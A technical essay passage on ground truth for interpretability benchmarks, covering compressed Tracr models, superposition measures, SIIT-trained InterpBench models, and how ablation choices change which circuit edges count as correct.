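The readings of −0.5 are interference, since they should be 0. They do little harm because the correct value still has the highest reading. For example, an attention head might select the tokens whose value equals the query's value. If both the query and the key have passed through W, a matching pair scores 1.5 and any other pair scores −0.75. The beginning-of-sequence token's score of 0.5 still falls between them, so after the scores are scaled by 100, the head attends to exactly the right tokens.

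The arrangement fails when more than one value is present at once. Storing 0 and 1 together gives readings of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both are read at half strength. Storing all three gives readings of zero, because the directions cancel. A one-hot variable avoids this because it has only one value at each position. Different variables, such as a token and its index, are always present together, so overlap between them causes interference at every position.

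The toy model relies on the same property. It compresses many features into a few dimensions and reconstructs them as ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) describes how the trained directions can form regular polygons if most features are usually zero. With five features in two dimensions, neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon have a dot product of 0.31, so an active feature interferes with its neighbours. A slightly negative b offsets this interference, and the ReLU removes what is left. Lindner's compression has no such step when it reads the stream, so the frozen layers have to work despite the interference.

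### Counting x's in six dimensions

Lindner's team could compress the 14 dimensions of the `frac_prevs` model to six with almost no loss in performance. Below six, the error grew.

In the overlap matrix of a version with eight dimensions, the input dimension for the token "x" and the two program variables, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly kept their own directions. The dimensions for the tokens a, b and c vanished because the program treats those tokens the same way. The values of the position index had overlapping directions, as expected from the three-value example, because each token has only one position.

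`is_x` and the input dimension for "x" also overlapped somewhat. They carry almost the same information, although the model fills in `is_x` only after the first MLP. A program computes later variables from earlier ones, and a compressed model can save space by storing related variables in similar directions.

The team also compressed the model to eight dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the activations vary most. PCA did not pick out the variables the program needs, because it does not use information about the task. If the inputs are random, the dimension for "a" varies as much as the dimension for "x".

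The researchers could interpret the overlap matrix only because the compiler had labelled all 14 original dimensions. Those labels still described the compressed model fairly well in this example, but not in the sorting model.

### Sorting with a different code

The compressed `sort_unique` model sorted lists with nearly perfect accuracy. To check whether it still ran the program, Lindner's team compared each layer's output with the compiled model's using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average stayed around 0.8, even though the layer loss had penalized differences between the outputs throughout training.

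The team traced the difference to `target_pos`, the count of smaller numbers in the list. The compiled model represents a count of 1 as (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0). The compressed model seemed to represent it on a single dimension, as a number that grows with the count.

That cannot be the whole explanation, because the second attention layer has to find the token whose count equals a given position, and a head that reads plain numbers cannot pick out a middle value. Something besides the number must reach the head. For example, the counts could lie on a slight curve instead of a straight line, which would be enough because the head multiplies its scores by 100.

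This undermines the model's use as an answer key. Suppose a researcher applies an interpretability method to the compressed sorter and concludes that the model stores the count as one number. That is roughly true, but it would be scored as wrong against the compiler's labels. A method that reported six separate directions, one per count, would get full marks even though the compressed model doesn't store the count that way.

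Part of the ground truth probably still holds after compression. The layers' weights are frozen, so a head with all-zero weights still does nothing, and the first MLP still produces the count, but the count is stored differently. Cosine similarity drops whenever the encoding changes, even if the variable is still in the same place and later layers use it in the same way. An interchange intervention on the MLP's whole output would better test whether the compressed model still follows the program at the level of whole components.

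Overlap also creates connections that the program does not contain. When the directions of two variables overlap, a head that reads one also picks up a little of the other, so it depends slightly on the component that wrote the other variable. An essay in the Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of interpretability reports, calls the weights behind such connections interference weights. It suggests that mechanistic analysis of a whole network may depend on whether researchers can ignore them. The ground-truth circuit of a compressed model therefore omits some connections that have an effect.

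### Repairing the answer key

Lindner's team tried other weightings of the two losses and got similar results, so giving the layer loss more weight probably would not fix the problem.

Another option is to compress many models and keep only those that pass a check, which must accept harmless changes of encoding and reject changes of algorithm. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* proposes a measure that might help. It tests whether a model's internal vectors resemble those of another model more than those of altered versions of itself. Two sets of vectors resemble each other if a linear map turns one into the other. A score of 1 means the two models are indistinguishable by this measure, and 0 means they are easy to tell apart.

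Sun and Toneva, who devised the measure, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list first and two count. They trained 100 variants of each program. Variants of the same program scored high against each other, while different sorting programs averaged 0.43 and sorting programs averaged 0.01 against counting programs. The measure separates different algorithms well, but an intermediate score would be hard to interpret if compression had changed a model only slightly. The sorter would be a hard case, because a linear map can turn a one-hot count into a number but cannot do the reverse.

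Instead of compressing a compiled model, researchers can train a new network to follow the program using strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), which penalises departures from a chosen circuit. This produces more natural weights, but it often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 programs from TracrBench and kept only the 8 that passed a reconstruction check. SIIT also fixes only which component carries a variable, not how the component encodes it, so researchers know which MLP holds a count but not which directions in its output represent it.

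TLang's hand-chosen directions need no training that might change the program, but the overlap may not resemble what gradient descent would produce.

### How much overlap a small program allows

Compression may produce little superposition even when it leaves the program intact. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment on Tracr models that reverse and sort sequences of up to five numbers. It added a ReLU after the projection, as in the toy model, so that small interference could cancel out.

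To measure superposition, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of the final layer. This is a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few directions from a long list. They took each direction's share of the total activation, p, and calculated

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

N is the number of dimensions. F is the number of features in use, with less weight given to rare or weak ones. If twelve features have equal shares, F is 12. Superposition means that ψ is greater than 1.

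The reversal model started with 45 dimensions and a ψ of about 0.3. Compression raised ψ to 1 but no further. Removing more dimensions reduced the number of features along with them, and the model's accuracy eventually collapsed. Reversal settled at 12 features and sorting at 10, as did transformers trained from scratch on the same tasks. Most of the 45 dimensions were therefore unnecessary, and compression removed them without making features share dimensions.

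Bereska and colleagues think the reason is that these tasks are not sparse. Superposition works when most features are zero most of the time. In `frac_prevs`, every position has a token, an index and the constant `one`, and often one or both of the program's variables, so three to five of the 14 dimensions are active at each position. A language model may represent thousands of concepts, but any given sentence involves only a few.

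The evidence comes from one layer of models for two small tasks, and it depends on the autoencoder finding the right features. In toy models, though, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true amount of overlap. Lindner's overlapping positions suggest that small programs allow some sharing. But Bereska's team had hoped to use compressed Tracr models to test their measure at many levels of superposition, and none of the models measured above 1.

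### Several known circuits in one network

A network that runs many programs, but only a few at a time, would be sparser. In *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks*, Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024) trained transformers to run several known circuits through the same MLPs, hoping to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things.

They wrote circuits for four tasks. One checks whether a string of brackets balances, and another checks whether it has more opening than closing brackets. The other two blank out repeated letters. One blanks out a letter only if it matches the letter just before it, so "a a b c c a" keeps its last "a", and the other blanks out every letter that has already appeared.

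To combine tasks, they put a token at the start of each input that identifies the task, and reserved one attention head for reading it. Each of the other heads belongs to one circuit, while the MLPs are shared by several. They trained the network with SIIT, modified so that each step could disturb several unused components at once. Otherwise, two unused heads might learn to compensate for each other, which would let them affect the output without being penalized.

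Swapping activations between tasks caused an unexpected problem when it replaced the task token for letters with the one for brackets, because the bracket circuit then received a letter it had no rule for. The researchers replaced any such token with a random one from the new task's vocabulary.

The researchers did not test whether the neurons became polysemantic. The training doesn't force neurons to be polysemantic, since an MLP with enough neurons can use separate ones for each task. The researchers chose not to assign different tasks to the same neurons because they wanted the overlap to arise from training. The task token also means that only one circuit matters on each input, which makes interference easy to avoid. And as the researchers point out, if a sparse autoencoder didn't find the expected features, nobody would know whether the autoencoder or the training had failed.

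Storing variables in overlapping directions is also easier than computing with them in that form. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) constructs a layer that computes the logical AND of every pair of its input features, using far fewer neurons than pairs. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) notes that in the standard toy model, the features overlap but each weight is used for only one feature. It therefore trains the model to output mixtures of its inputs, so that the circuits have to share weights.

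Researchers can be wrong about what a trained toy model computes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) tested an interpretability method on three models whose mechanisms it presented as known, and reported that the method found the mechanisms in all three. One of the models seemed to compute 100 separate ReLU functions with only 50 neurons, but *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (Bhagat, Molas-Medina et al., 2026) found that it probably did not.

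The network's inputs passed through a random embedding whose directions were not quite perpendicular, so a little of each input leaked into the targets for the others. Bhagat's team rewrote the model as a single layer trained to output ReLU(x) + Mx, where the matrix M contains the leakage. A network that computed 50 of the functions perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 0.083. The trained network beat this on sparse inputs by exploiting the leakage. A network trained without leakage did not beat it, and one trained with leakage lost its advantage as soon as the team continued training it on clean targets. Stefan Heimersheim is an author of both papers.

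Writing the weights by hand avoids this risk. Linsefors and Bushnaq (2025), in *Circuits in superposition 2*, describe a way to fit T small circuits, each d neurons wide, into one network that is D neurons wide. They copy each small neuron onto several neurons of the large network and arrange the copies so that no two circuits share more than one neuron in each group. The post corrects an earlier version in which errors grew too quickly from layer to layer. If at most z circuits are active at once, the number that fit is roughly

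$$T_{\max} \approx \frac{D^2}{z^2 d^2}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The number of features that a layer can merely store grows exponentially with D. Computation is more expensive because a circuit's weights remain in the network when the circuit is off. Signals from active circuits leak into inactive ones that share their neurons, and in the next layer they return as noise. The noise first appears in the second layer, so one-layer toy models cannot show it.

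A sequel, *Rotations in superposition*, built such a network with 1,000 neurons per layer. The network holds 557 circuits of four neurons each, which would need 2,228 neurons if they did not overlap. If a switch variable is on, each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector five times by an angle specific to that circuit. The switch passes through a step function in every layer, which removes any error smaller than 0.25.

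With one circuit active, all 557 circuits did better than a trivial guess for the first two rotations, and the average circuit did so for four. With three active, at least one failed on the first rotation. Once the errors were large enough to turn on neurons that should have been off, those neurons added more noise, and the errors grew faster and faster. The formula would allow tens of thousands of circuits of this size, but it leaves out constant factors, and the researchers struggled to fit about 500.

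The circuits in a network like this are known exactly and do overlap, although the network has no attention heads and its circuits never exchange information. It may also be crowded enough to be realistic. Bushnaq reports very early results from splitting the weights of GPT-2 small into independent pieces, and a layer rarely had more pieces than neurons. If that holds up, a benchmark could resemble a small language model without extreme crowding.

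## Training ordinary-looking models to follow a known circuit

A compiled model, compressed or not, keeps the weights that the compiler wrote. Researchers can instead train a network from random weights by gradient descent, adding losses that push it to compute the answer the way a chosen program does. The resulting weights are more natural, but training, unlike compilation, doesn't guarantee that the network follows the program, so researchers have to test whether it does.

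### Training on swaps

Geiger and colleagues turned interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps on which a network and a program agree, into a training method called interchange intervention training (IIT). The researcher picks a program, decides which part of the network should hold each variable, and trains the network to give the program's output after every swap. In the notation of the IIA formula, the loss for a variable v is

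$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IIT}} = \sum_{b,s \in X} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(\mathrm{II}(P, b, s, v),\; \mathrm{II}(N, b, s, \Pi(v))\Big)$$

The formula has no κ because the loss uses the network's raw scores, not its final answer. The program supplies the correct label for each swap, so the researcher doesn't have to collect labels.

A training step performs one swap and compares the network's output with the program's. The gradient flows backwards from the output and splits at the swapped activations. One part goes back through the base run and the other through the source run, so the weights below that point receive gradients from both runs.

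A single IIT step repairs the small AND network, whose answers were all correct although its IIA was only 81.25%. The step uses the swap that left 0.45 and 0.5 in the two units and made the network wrongly return false. The published weights match a gradient step of size 0.1 on the cross-entropy loss:

| | before | after |
|---|---|---|
| first unit's weight on the first input | 0.45 | 0.5012 |
| second unit's weight on the second input | 0.5 | 0.5512 |
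| output weight of the first unit | 1 | 1.0231 |
| output weight of the second unit | 1 | 1.0256 |
| bias | −1 | −0.9488 |

The same swap now gives 1.0231 × 0.5012 + 1.0256 × 0.5512 − 0.9488, or about 0.13, which is positive, so the network returns true. It now matches the program on all 32 swaps. Testing the network's answers on ordinary inputs would never have revealed the fault, because no ordinary input could have put the two units in the state that exposed it.

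Geiger's team proves that a loss of zero implies an IIA of 100%. The reverse doesn't hold, since the repaired AND network has an IIA of 100% but still has some loss. This is convenient because training rarely reaches zero loss.

Interchange intervention training (IIT) was developed to help networks generalise, not to build test cases for interpretability. In one experiment, each image shows four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images leave out certain digits in each of the three answer positions. With ordinary training, an image network got 99.1% of the training images right and none of the test images. With IIT, which tied each quarter of an early layer to the digit in the same quarter of the image, the network got 93.9% of the test images right, and its interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on them rose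 from 20.6% to 94.9%.

In another experiment, the team trained BERT, an older language model, to label the logical relation between two sentences. They compared IIT with data augmentation, which uses the program only to generate extra training examples. Both methods produced models that answered almost perfectly, but IIA was very low after data augmentation, so training on examples labelled by the program did not make the network compute like the program.

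These experiments also show that a high IIA applies only to the kind of input used to measure it. Part of the success on the digits came from swaps between different positions, such as putting the network's representation of the top-right digit where the bottom-left one belongs. Without those swaps, the IIA was 99.5% on the training images and 16.9% on the test images. The results also depended on which layers held the variables. Tying them to layers near the output did not work for the image network, while BERT did badly when its variable was in the first few layers.

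### What IIT leaves unchecked

IIT swaps only the parts of the network that the researcher has aligned with the program, so the other parts can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues show this with a program that computes 3x + 2 and a network with three nodes, only one of which is aligned. Suppose the nodes' outputs add up to the answer, and the aligned node computes 3x while the other two compute x + 2 and −x.

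| | aligned node | node x + 2 | node −x | output | should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1, no swap | 3 | 3 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| aligned node from x = 4 | 12 | 3 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| node x + 2 from x = 4 | 3 | 6 | −1 | 8 | 5 |

The network always gives the correct answer and has an IIA of 100%. But the node that computes x + 2 has no counterpart in the program, so swapping it should not affect the answer, yet doing so changes the answer from 5 to 8. A method that ablated one node at a time would find that all three nodes matter, and two of those findings would count as mistakes when compared with the program.

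In a network this simple, IIT constrains the unaligned nodes as a group. Swapping in the aligned node's value from another input is equivalent to swapping all the other nodes with base and source reversed. The sum of the unaligned nodes therefore has to be constant, and here it is always 2. But individual unaligned nodes can still vary with the input, as long as their changes cancel.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) closes this gap with one more loss. For a component u that has no counterpart in the program,

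$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{strict}} = \sum_{b,s \in X} \mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\; \mathrm{II}(N, b, s, u)\Big)$$

where y_b is the correct output for the base input. The last row of the table would incur this loss. A node that always outputs 2 would not, because the swap replaces 2 with 2. SIIT therefore allows a component outside the circuit to supply a constant that the answer needs, and the "+ 2" of the program could stay outside the aligned node for good.

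### The training loop

For each pair of inputs, the SIIT loop takes three gradient steps. It picks a program variable at random, swaps it in both models, and updates the network to reduce the IIT loss. It then picks an unaligned component, swaps it, and updates the network to reduce the strictness loss. Finally, it runs the network without a swap and updates it to reduce the behaviour loss, the difference between the network's output and the correct one.

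Gupta's team gave the IIT and behaviour losses a weight of 1 and the strictness loss a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. When they varied the strictness weight on four tasks, they usually got the best results at about 0.5. Lower weights let unaligned components affect the output more, and higher weights lowered the IIA. Changing the random initialization made almost no difference on some tasks but changed the scores by several percentage points on others.

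The three separate steps are awkward because each one moves the network towards a different goal. Anders and Garriga-Alonso found that adding the losses together and taking a single step worked worse with the default settings of the Adam optimizer. Adam keeps two running averages based on past gradients, and they suspected that old gradients were affecting these averages for too long. When they shortened the longer average, the single step converged. Gupta's team adopted the single step for the models they added later, along with the practice of swapping a random half of the unaligned components together each time.

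### From a Tracr model to a larger network

INTERPBENCH is the resulting benchmark of semi-synthetic models. For nearly all of them, a Tracr model serves as the program, and its heads and MLPs are the variables. The new network has the same number of layers as the Tracr model but up to four attention heads per layer, where a Tracr model usually has one or two. Each Tracr head corresponds to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new network, and each Tracr MLP to the MLP in the same layer. The new network's heads are half as wide as Tracr's, and its MLPs are four times as wide as its residual stream.

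With the extra heads, an interpretability method has to rule out components that are not in the circuit. The circuit of `frac_prevs`, for example, is one MLP and one head, so in a network with two layers of four heads, the other seven heads and the last MLP lie outside it.

Most of the networks are tiny. For example, one that doubles each number in its input has a four-dimensional residual stream and a total of 384 weights in its heads and MLPs, according to the metadata iarcuschin published with a batch of additions to the benchmark (*Add new models*).

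For the largest models, which perform indirect object identification, Gupta's team simplified the circuit that Wang's team had found in GPT-2 small. One step finds the repeated name, another passes it on, and the last raises the score of every other name. Each step corresponds to a whole layer of a new six-layer network.

Training uses 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs per task and takes one to eight hours on one graphics processor. For the 16 main Tracr-based models, training stops when IIA and strict IIA both reach 100% on separate validation inputs. Strict IIA is the share of swaps on unaligned components that leave the output unchanged.

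The 100% rule is less strict than it sounds. According to Anders and Garriga-Alonso, the original check swapped only one component in each validation batch, so it could miss a rare failure. iarcuschin's posted metadata lists a stopping threshold of 99.9% for at least some of the later models. Gupta's team reports an IIA of at least 99.9% for all the later models. The lowest strict IIA is 99.6%, for a model that counts how often each token occurs.

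Gupta's team counts 86 models in the benchmark, 85 based on Tracr and one for indirect object identification. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, a 2026 paper that audited the benchmark, gives the same total but counts 84 based on Tracr and two for indirect object identification.

The 85 models are made up of 16 main models and 69 later ones, but case 19, which removes consecutive duplicate tokens, is on both lists. The benchmark's folder listing on Hugging Face shows separate folders for two indirect object identification models, `ioi` and `ioi_next_token`.

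### Does anything outside the circuit matter?

Gupta's team tested the finished models by swapping one component at a time and recording how often this made the output wrong. For tasks with a numerical answer, a change of 0.05 or more counted as wrong. They also trained models with IIT but without the strictness loss. In those models, swapping several of the components outside the circuit often changed the output, so the known circuit is not a reliable answer key for models trained with IIT alone.

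SIIT clearly separates components in the circuit from those outside it. In 11 of the 16 main models, every component in the circuit changes the output on every swap. Outside the circuit, the typical component has no effect in any of the models, and the largest effect is 9%, in the `frac_prevs` model. That is low, but a model with 100% strict IIA would have no effects outside the circuit.

The circuit of the model that copies its input has the opposite error. It includes a component even though swapping it never changes the answer, so a method that correctly left that component out would lose points.

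SIIT trains a network on swaps, so the network should do best on tests that use them. Gupta's team therefore repeated the measurements with mean and zero ablation, and also removed all the components outside the circuit at once. The table below gives the results for some of the models. Its middle columns show the share of outputs that change when a single component outside the circuit is ablated.

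| task | largest effect, swap | largest effect, mean | median effect, zero | largest effect, zero | accuracy with everything outside set to its mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fraction of x's so far (case 3) | 9% | 9% | 0% | 43% | 0% |
| opening minus closing brackets (case 4) | 0% | 0% | 75% | 100% | 53% |
| copy the input (case 8) | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 63% |
| detect spam words (case 20) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% | 100% |
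| extract unique tokens (case 21) | 4% | 4% | 0% | 11% | 89% |

Mean ablation of single components agrees with the swaps, but zero ablation does not. In eight of the 16 models, at least one component outside the circuit changes some outputs when set to zero, and in the bracket model most components outside the circuit do. In the spam detector, zeroing the circuit has no effect, while zeroing a component outside it changes 10% of the outputs.

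The strictness loss explains much of this. It requires a component's output to stop depending on the input in any way that matters, but it doesn't require the output to be zero. Zeroing a component therefore removes any constant that later layers rely on. Gupta's team treats the zero-ablation results as a possible sign that the circuits are not entirely true, but points out that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

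They looked for components outside the circuit that might contribute to the computation, and judged that most of those with a large zero-ablation effect had small outputs that varied little. Their example is a head in the `frac_prevs` model with an effect of 42% and an output size of 1.51 ± 0.55. But an MLP in the word-counting model, which they single out as needing more study, has a similar output size of 1.33 ± 0.55. A spread of more than a third of the average doesn't look much like a constant output, so I would not rule out that the components they dismissed contribute to the computation.

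The results in the last column of the table are harder to explain away. With everything outside the circuit set to its mean, the `frac_prevs` model's output is never within 0.05 of the right answer, and the model that copies its input is right only 63% of the time. If the ablated components gave the same output on every input, setting them to their means would change nothing, however many were ablated at once. Gupta's team suggests that ablating so much at once pushes the network into states that don't occur in normal use. That may be part of the explanation, but the drop probably also means that these components carry some information about the input and that the rest of the network uses it.

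This could happen because small errors add up. If eight components each shift the answer by 0.04, each passes the test alone, but together they can shift it by 0.32. It could also happen because components are redundant. Removing one has no noticeable effect as long as a similar one remains, and the original strictness loss swapped only one component at a time.

For `frac_prevs`, the team loosened the tolerance to see how far off the answers were. Accuracy was 29% within 0.1 of the original output, 84% within 0.25 and 99% within 0.5. Neither the 84% nor the 99% is strong evidence. The correct answer is a fraction between 0 and 1, so a model that always answered 0.5 would score 100% at the loosest tolerance.

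The answer key accurately identifies only the components that change the output when researchers swap them one at a time, on inputs like those used in training. It leaves out constants that the model needs, and it may leave out components that matter only in combination. A method that relies on zero ablation would probably report components outside the bracket model's circuit as important. The model does fail without them, but each one would count as a mistake under the key.

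### How many different circuits there are

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* trains a separate network to predict a model's circuit, then tests it on models it hasn't seen. The test models had to be independent of the training models, because the network could score well on a circuit it had already seen by remembering it. The audit counted two models as related if they matched on any of five checks, such as having identical programs after renaming the variables and blanking out the constants, or having circuits of the same shape with the same kind of component in each place.

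The audit kept 33 of the 84 Tracr-based models. It removed 48 that had the same circuit as one of eight models it kept, one that was defective, and two that were too closely related to a test model. It then added eight new models, described below, and sorted all the models into groups of related models. The working Tracr-based models, new and old, fall into 23 groups.

This follows from the choice of tasks. Judging by their descriptions, about 40 of the 59 programs that Gupta's team took from TracrBench, the hand-checked set of RASP programs, process each token independently. They take its sine, round it, or check whether it is prime, and Tracr can compile any of these into a single MLP. Seven of the ten models in iarcuschin's batch have identical circuit-label files, including the models for absolute values, Fibonacci numbers and arcsines.

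A method's average score over all 86 models therefore mostly reflects its performance on a few simple circuits. The 16 main models have a similar weakness. In eight of them, every circuit component has exactly the same effect under mean ablation, which suggests that the circuit is a single component. A single component is much easier to find than a chain of heads and MLPs.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso reviewed the benchmark's early models and concluded that some did not work as intended and others had merely memorised their task. They considered cases 3, 4, 18, 19 and 21 the most robust. These five models also have the most interesting tasks, but all of them have components outside the circuit that matter under zero ablation, so their ground truth is in some doubt.

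The audit shows how hard it is to fix this by training, since it could add only eight of 30 candidates. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks did not behave like their programs on new inputs after the researchers reloaded the saved weights.

A failure rate of about 70% suggests that SIIT works on a narrower range of programs than the benchmark's near-perfect scores imply. If the candidates were programs that Gupta's team had left out, the published collection may consist largely of tasks that were easy to train models on. A longer search over the loss weights might have prevented some of the failures, because the results depend heavily on those settings.

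### Letting training choose the program

IIT and SIIT start from a program and train a network to match it. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) describes a way to train a model with a readable program without choosing the program in advance. It restricts the architecture and the training procedure so that the trained network can always be converted into a discrete program. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* lists these Transformer Programs alongside work that tries to recover programs from transformers.

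Here, researchers train the network on data and then convert it into code, which provides the ground truth about what the network learned. This method needs no strictness loss, because the program describes the whole network and not only the parts that someone aligned with it. It also avoids the SIIT failures in which training never reaches the intended algorithm, since there is no intended algorithm.

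The disadvantage is that researchers cannot choose the algorithm or require a particular circuit structure, such as a head that depends on two earlier MLPs. Training may also find a program that is long or strange, though still exact. The restrictions make the network less ordinary than SIIT models, which are standard transformers except that the Tracr-based ones inherit Tracr's lack of layer normalisation. An interpretability method that works on a Transformer Program could be relying on the restrictions that make the program readable.

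## Deciding which circuit counts as correct and scoring a recovered one

A circuit-discovery method returns a list of edges, or a score for every edge, and researchers compare the result with the ground-truth circuit. A compiled model's program doesn't fully determine which edges are correct, because an edge can carry a value that the program uses but that is the same for every input. Whether such an edge belongs in the circuit depends on what the experiment replaces that value with.

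### An edge that carries only positions

The `frac_prevs` model, called tracr-xproportion in work on circuit discovery, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are x. Its program needs three edges. The first runs from the input to the first MLP, which writes `is_x`. The second runs from that MLP to the head in the second attention layer, which averages `is_x`, and the third runs from that head to the output.

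The head also reads the input directly, because it needs each token's position to know which tokens came earlier. On the input x, a, c, x, ablating this fourth edge has very different effects depending on the replacement:

| replacement for what the head reads from the input | head's output at the four tokens |
|---|---|
| none (normal run) | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| zeros | 2/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5 |
| vectors from another input of the same length | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
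| mean over many inputs, separately for each position | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
| mean over many inputs and all positions | 2/5, 2/5, 2/5, 2/5 |

Zero ablation sets every attention score to 0, so the head gives the beginning-of-sequence token and the four other tokens a weight of 1/5 each. Two of the five have an `is_x` of 1, so the average is always 2/5. Resample ablation uses vectors from another input, which has different tokens but the same positions. The head uses only the positions, so the replacement has no effect. The edge therefore counts as necessary under zero ablation and irrelevant under resample ablation. Under mean ablation it can count as either, depending on how the researcher takes the mean.

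### Two answer keys for the same model

In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues tested three algorithms on this model and on a compiled model that reverses a list. ACDC, which they introduced, removes edges one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters. Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns which components to keep, and Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) estimates each component's importance from gradients.

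The circuits they treated as correct included the edges that carry only positions. These circuits had 10 edges for the proportion model and 15 for reversal, because they counted a head's query, key and value inputs as separate nodes. They scored the algorithms by edge AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen circuit edge ranks above a randomly chosen non-circuit edge.

| model and ablation | ACDC | SP | HISP |
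|---|---|---|---|
| proportion, resample | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| proportion, zero | 1.000 | 0.829 | 0.679 |
| reversal, resample | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |
| reversal, zero | 1.000 | 0.801 | 0.577 |

ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly with zero ablation at any threshold above zero, but it did badly on both with resample ablation. This made resample ablation seem unsuitable for compiled models.

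Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, traced the problem to Conmy's answer key, which listed the edges necessary under zero ablation even though the algorithms had searched with resample ablation. They replaced it with the edges necessary under resample ablation. For the proportion model, the new key leaves out the edge from the input to the head. All three algorithms then recovered both circuits perfectly.

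The new key accounts for all of ACDC's improvement but only part of SP's and HISP's. Conmy's team had run SP and HISP on components and then included every edge between two important components. This procedure may be unable to rank the edges correctly, because two important components can have an unimportant edge between them. Miller's team changed both algorithms to score edges directly.

A perfect score is also less impressive under the new key. The key contains the edges whose resample ablation would change the output, and ACDC searches for them by resample ablation, so a careful search is almost certain to match the key unless edges back each other up. The result shows that the search works, which the old key had hidden, but not that resample ablation was the right way to define the circuit.

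Conmy's team knew about the position problem. Their appendix says they scrambled the position codes in the inputs that supplied the replacement values, because otherwise ACDC missed components that depend only on position. With scrambled positions, resample ablation destroys the same information as zero ablation, and the old key would be correct. ACDC's low scores are hard to reconcile with this, so the scored runs probably did not benefit from the scrambling.

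### Whether the ablation defines the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that "the ablation partly determines the task". The zero-ablation circuit is correct if working out positions is part of the task, and the resample-ablation circuit is correct if it isn't. Similarly, for the indirect-object task, they say zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model output a name at all, while mean ablation suits one who only wants to know how the model picks the right name.

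Compiled models can still provide ground truth despite this disagreement. The program was the same under both answer keys, and nobody disputed what the head does. The dispute arose because the first key left the replacement value implicit, and it was easy to settle because the model's program was known. Anyone can work out which edges are necessary from the program, a set of inputs and a replacement value, as in the table of ablations above, so a complete answer key has to state all three.

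The dispute undermines any comparison between methods that use different ablations but share one answer key. A circuit found by resample ablation can also be an incomplete explanation. Someone who rebuilt the proportion model from the three remaining edges would have a head that couldn't tell which tokens came earlier. One remedy would be to label each edge in the answer key by whether the information it carries varies across inputs or stays constant, and to score the two groups separately.

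In language models, the choice of ablation changes the results, and there is no known program to check them against. Miller's team lists six choices researchers make when ablating, such as whether to replace whole components or single edges and whether to treat token positions separately. Seven earlier studies had each used a different combination. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small kept 87% of the model's performance in the original test, but its median score was well over 100% when Miller's team ablated edges at specific token positions. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation.

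Resample ablation also biases the result. Another circuit that Miller's team tested helps Pythia-2.8B, a language model, recall which of three sports an athlete plays. When the whole model was mean-ablated, it answered correctly about a third of the time, as random guessing would. When it was resample-ablated, it answered correctly 0% of the time, because the replacement values came from an athlete in a different sport and favored a wrong answer.

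*Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity to the ablation method in newer models. Circuits found with resample ablation for a task about Python documentation scored 0.00 under mean ablation in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but one in Llama-3.2-1B still scored 0.92.

### Several circuits can pass the same test

Fixing the inputs and the ablation still doesn't guarantee a single answer. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and six components that each output one bit:

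$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$$

The symbol ⊕ is exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The model combines all six bits with XOR. Equal bits cancel, so its answer is always x₂. Leaving a component out of a circuit means leaving its bit out of the combination, and a circuit is faithful if it gives x₂ on every input. Hadad's team distinguishes four standards for calling a faithful circuit minimal:

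| standard | requirement | example |
|---|---|---|
| quasi-minimal | removing at least one component breaks it | v₁ to v₅ |
| locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| subset-minimal | no smaller faithful circuit lies inside it | v₂, v₄ |
| cardinally minimal | no faithful circuit anywhere has fewer components | v₁ |

Even the third standard leaves five circuits: v₁ alone, and any pair that combines v₂ or v₃ with v₄ or v₅. None of the pairs contains v₁, so if the answer key were v₁, a method that returned v₂ and v₄ would score zero even though its circuit works perfectly. A search that removes one component at a time can drop v₆, but then removing any other component changes the answer, so it stops with five components even though v₁ alone is enough.

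The search gets stuck because adding a component can break a faithful circuit. For instance, v₁ is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. Hadad's team proves that if adding components never breaks faithfulness, the one-at-a-time search always ends at a subset-minimal circuit. They also describe a test with this property. The circuit has to match the model, within a tolerance, on every input in a continuous range and for every replacement value that inputs in an equally wide or wider range could produce. (The proof also assumes that any mixture of such replacement values is itself a possible one.)

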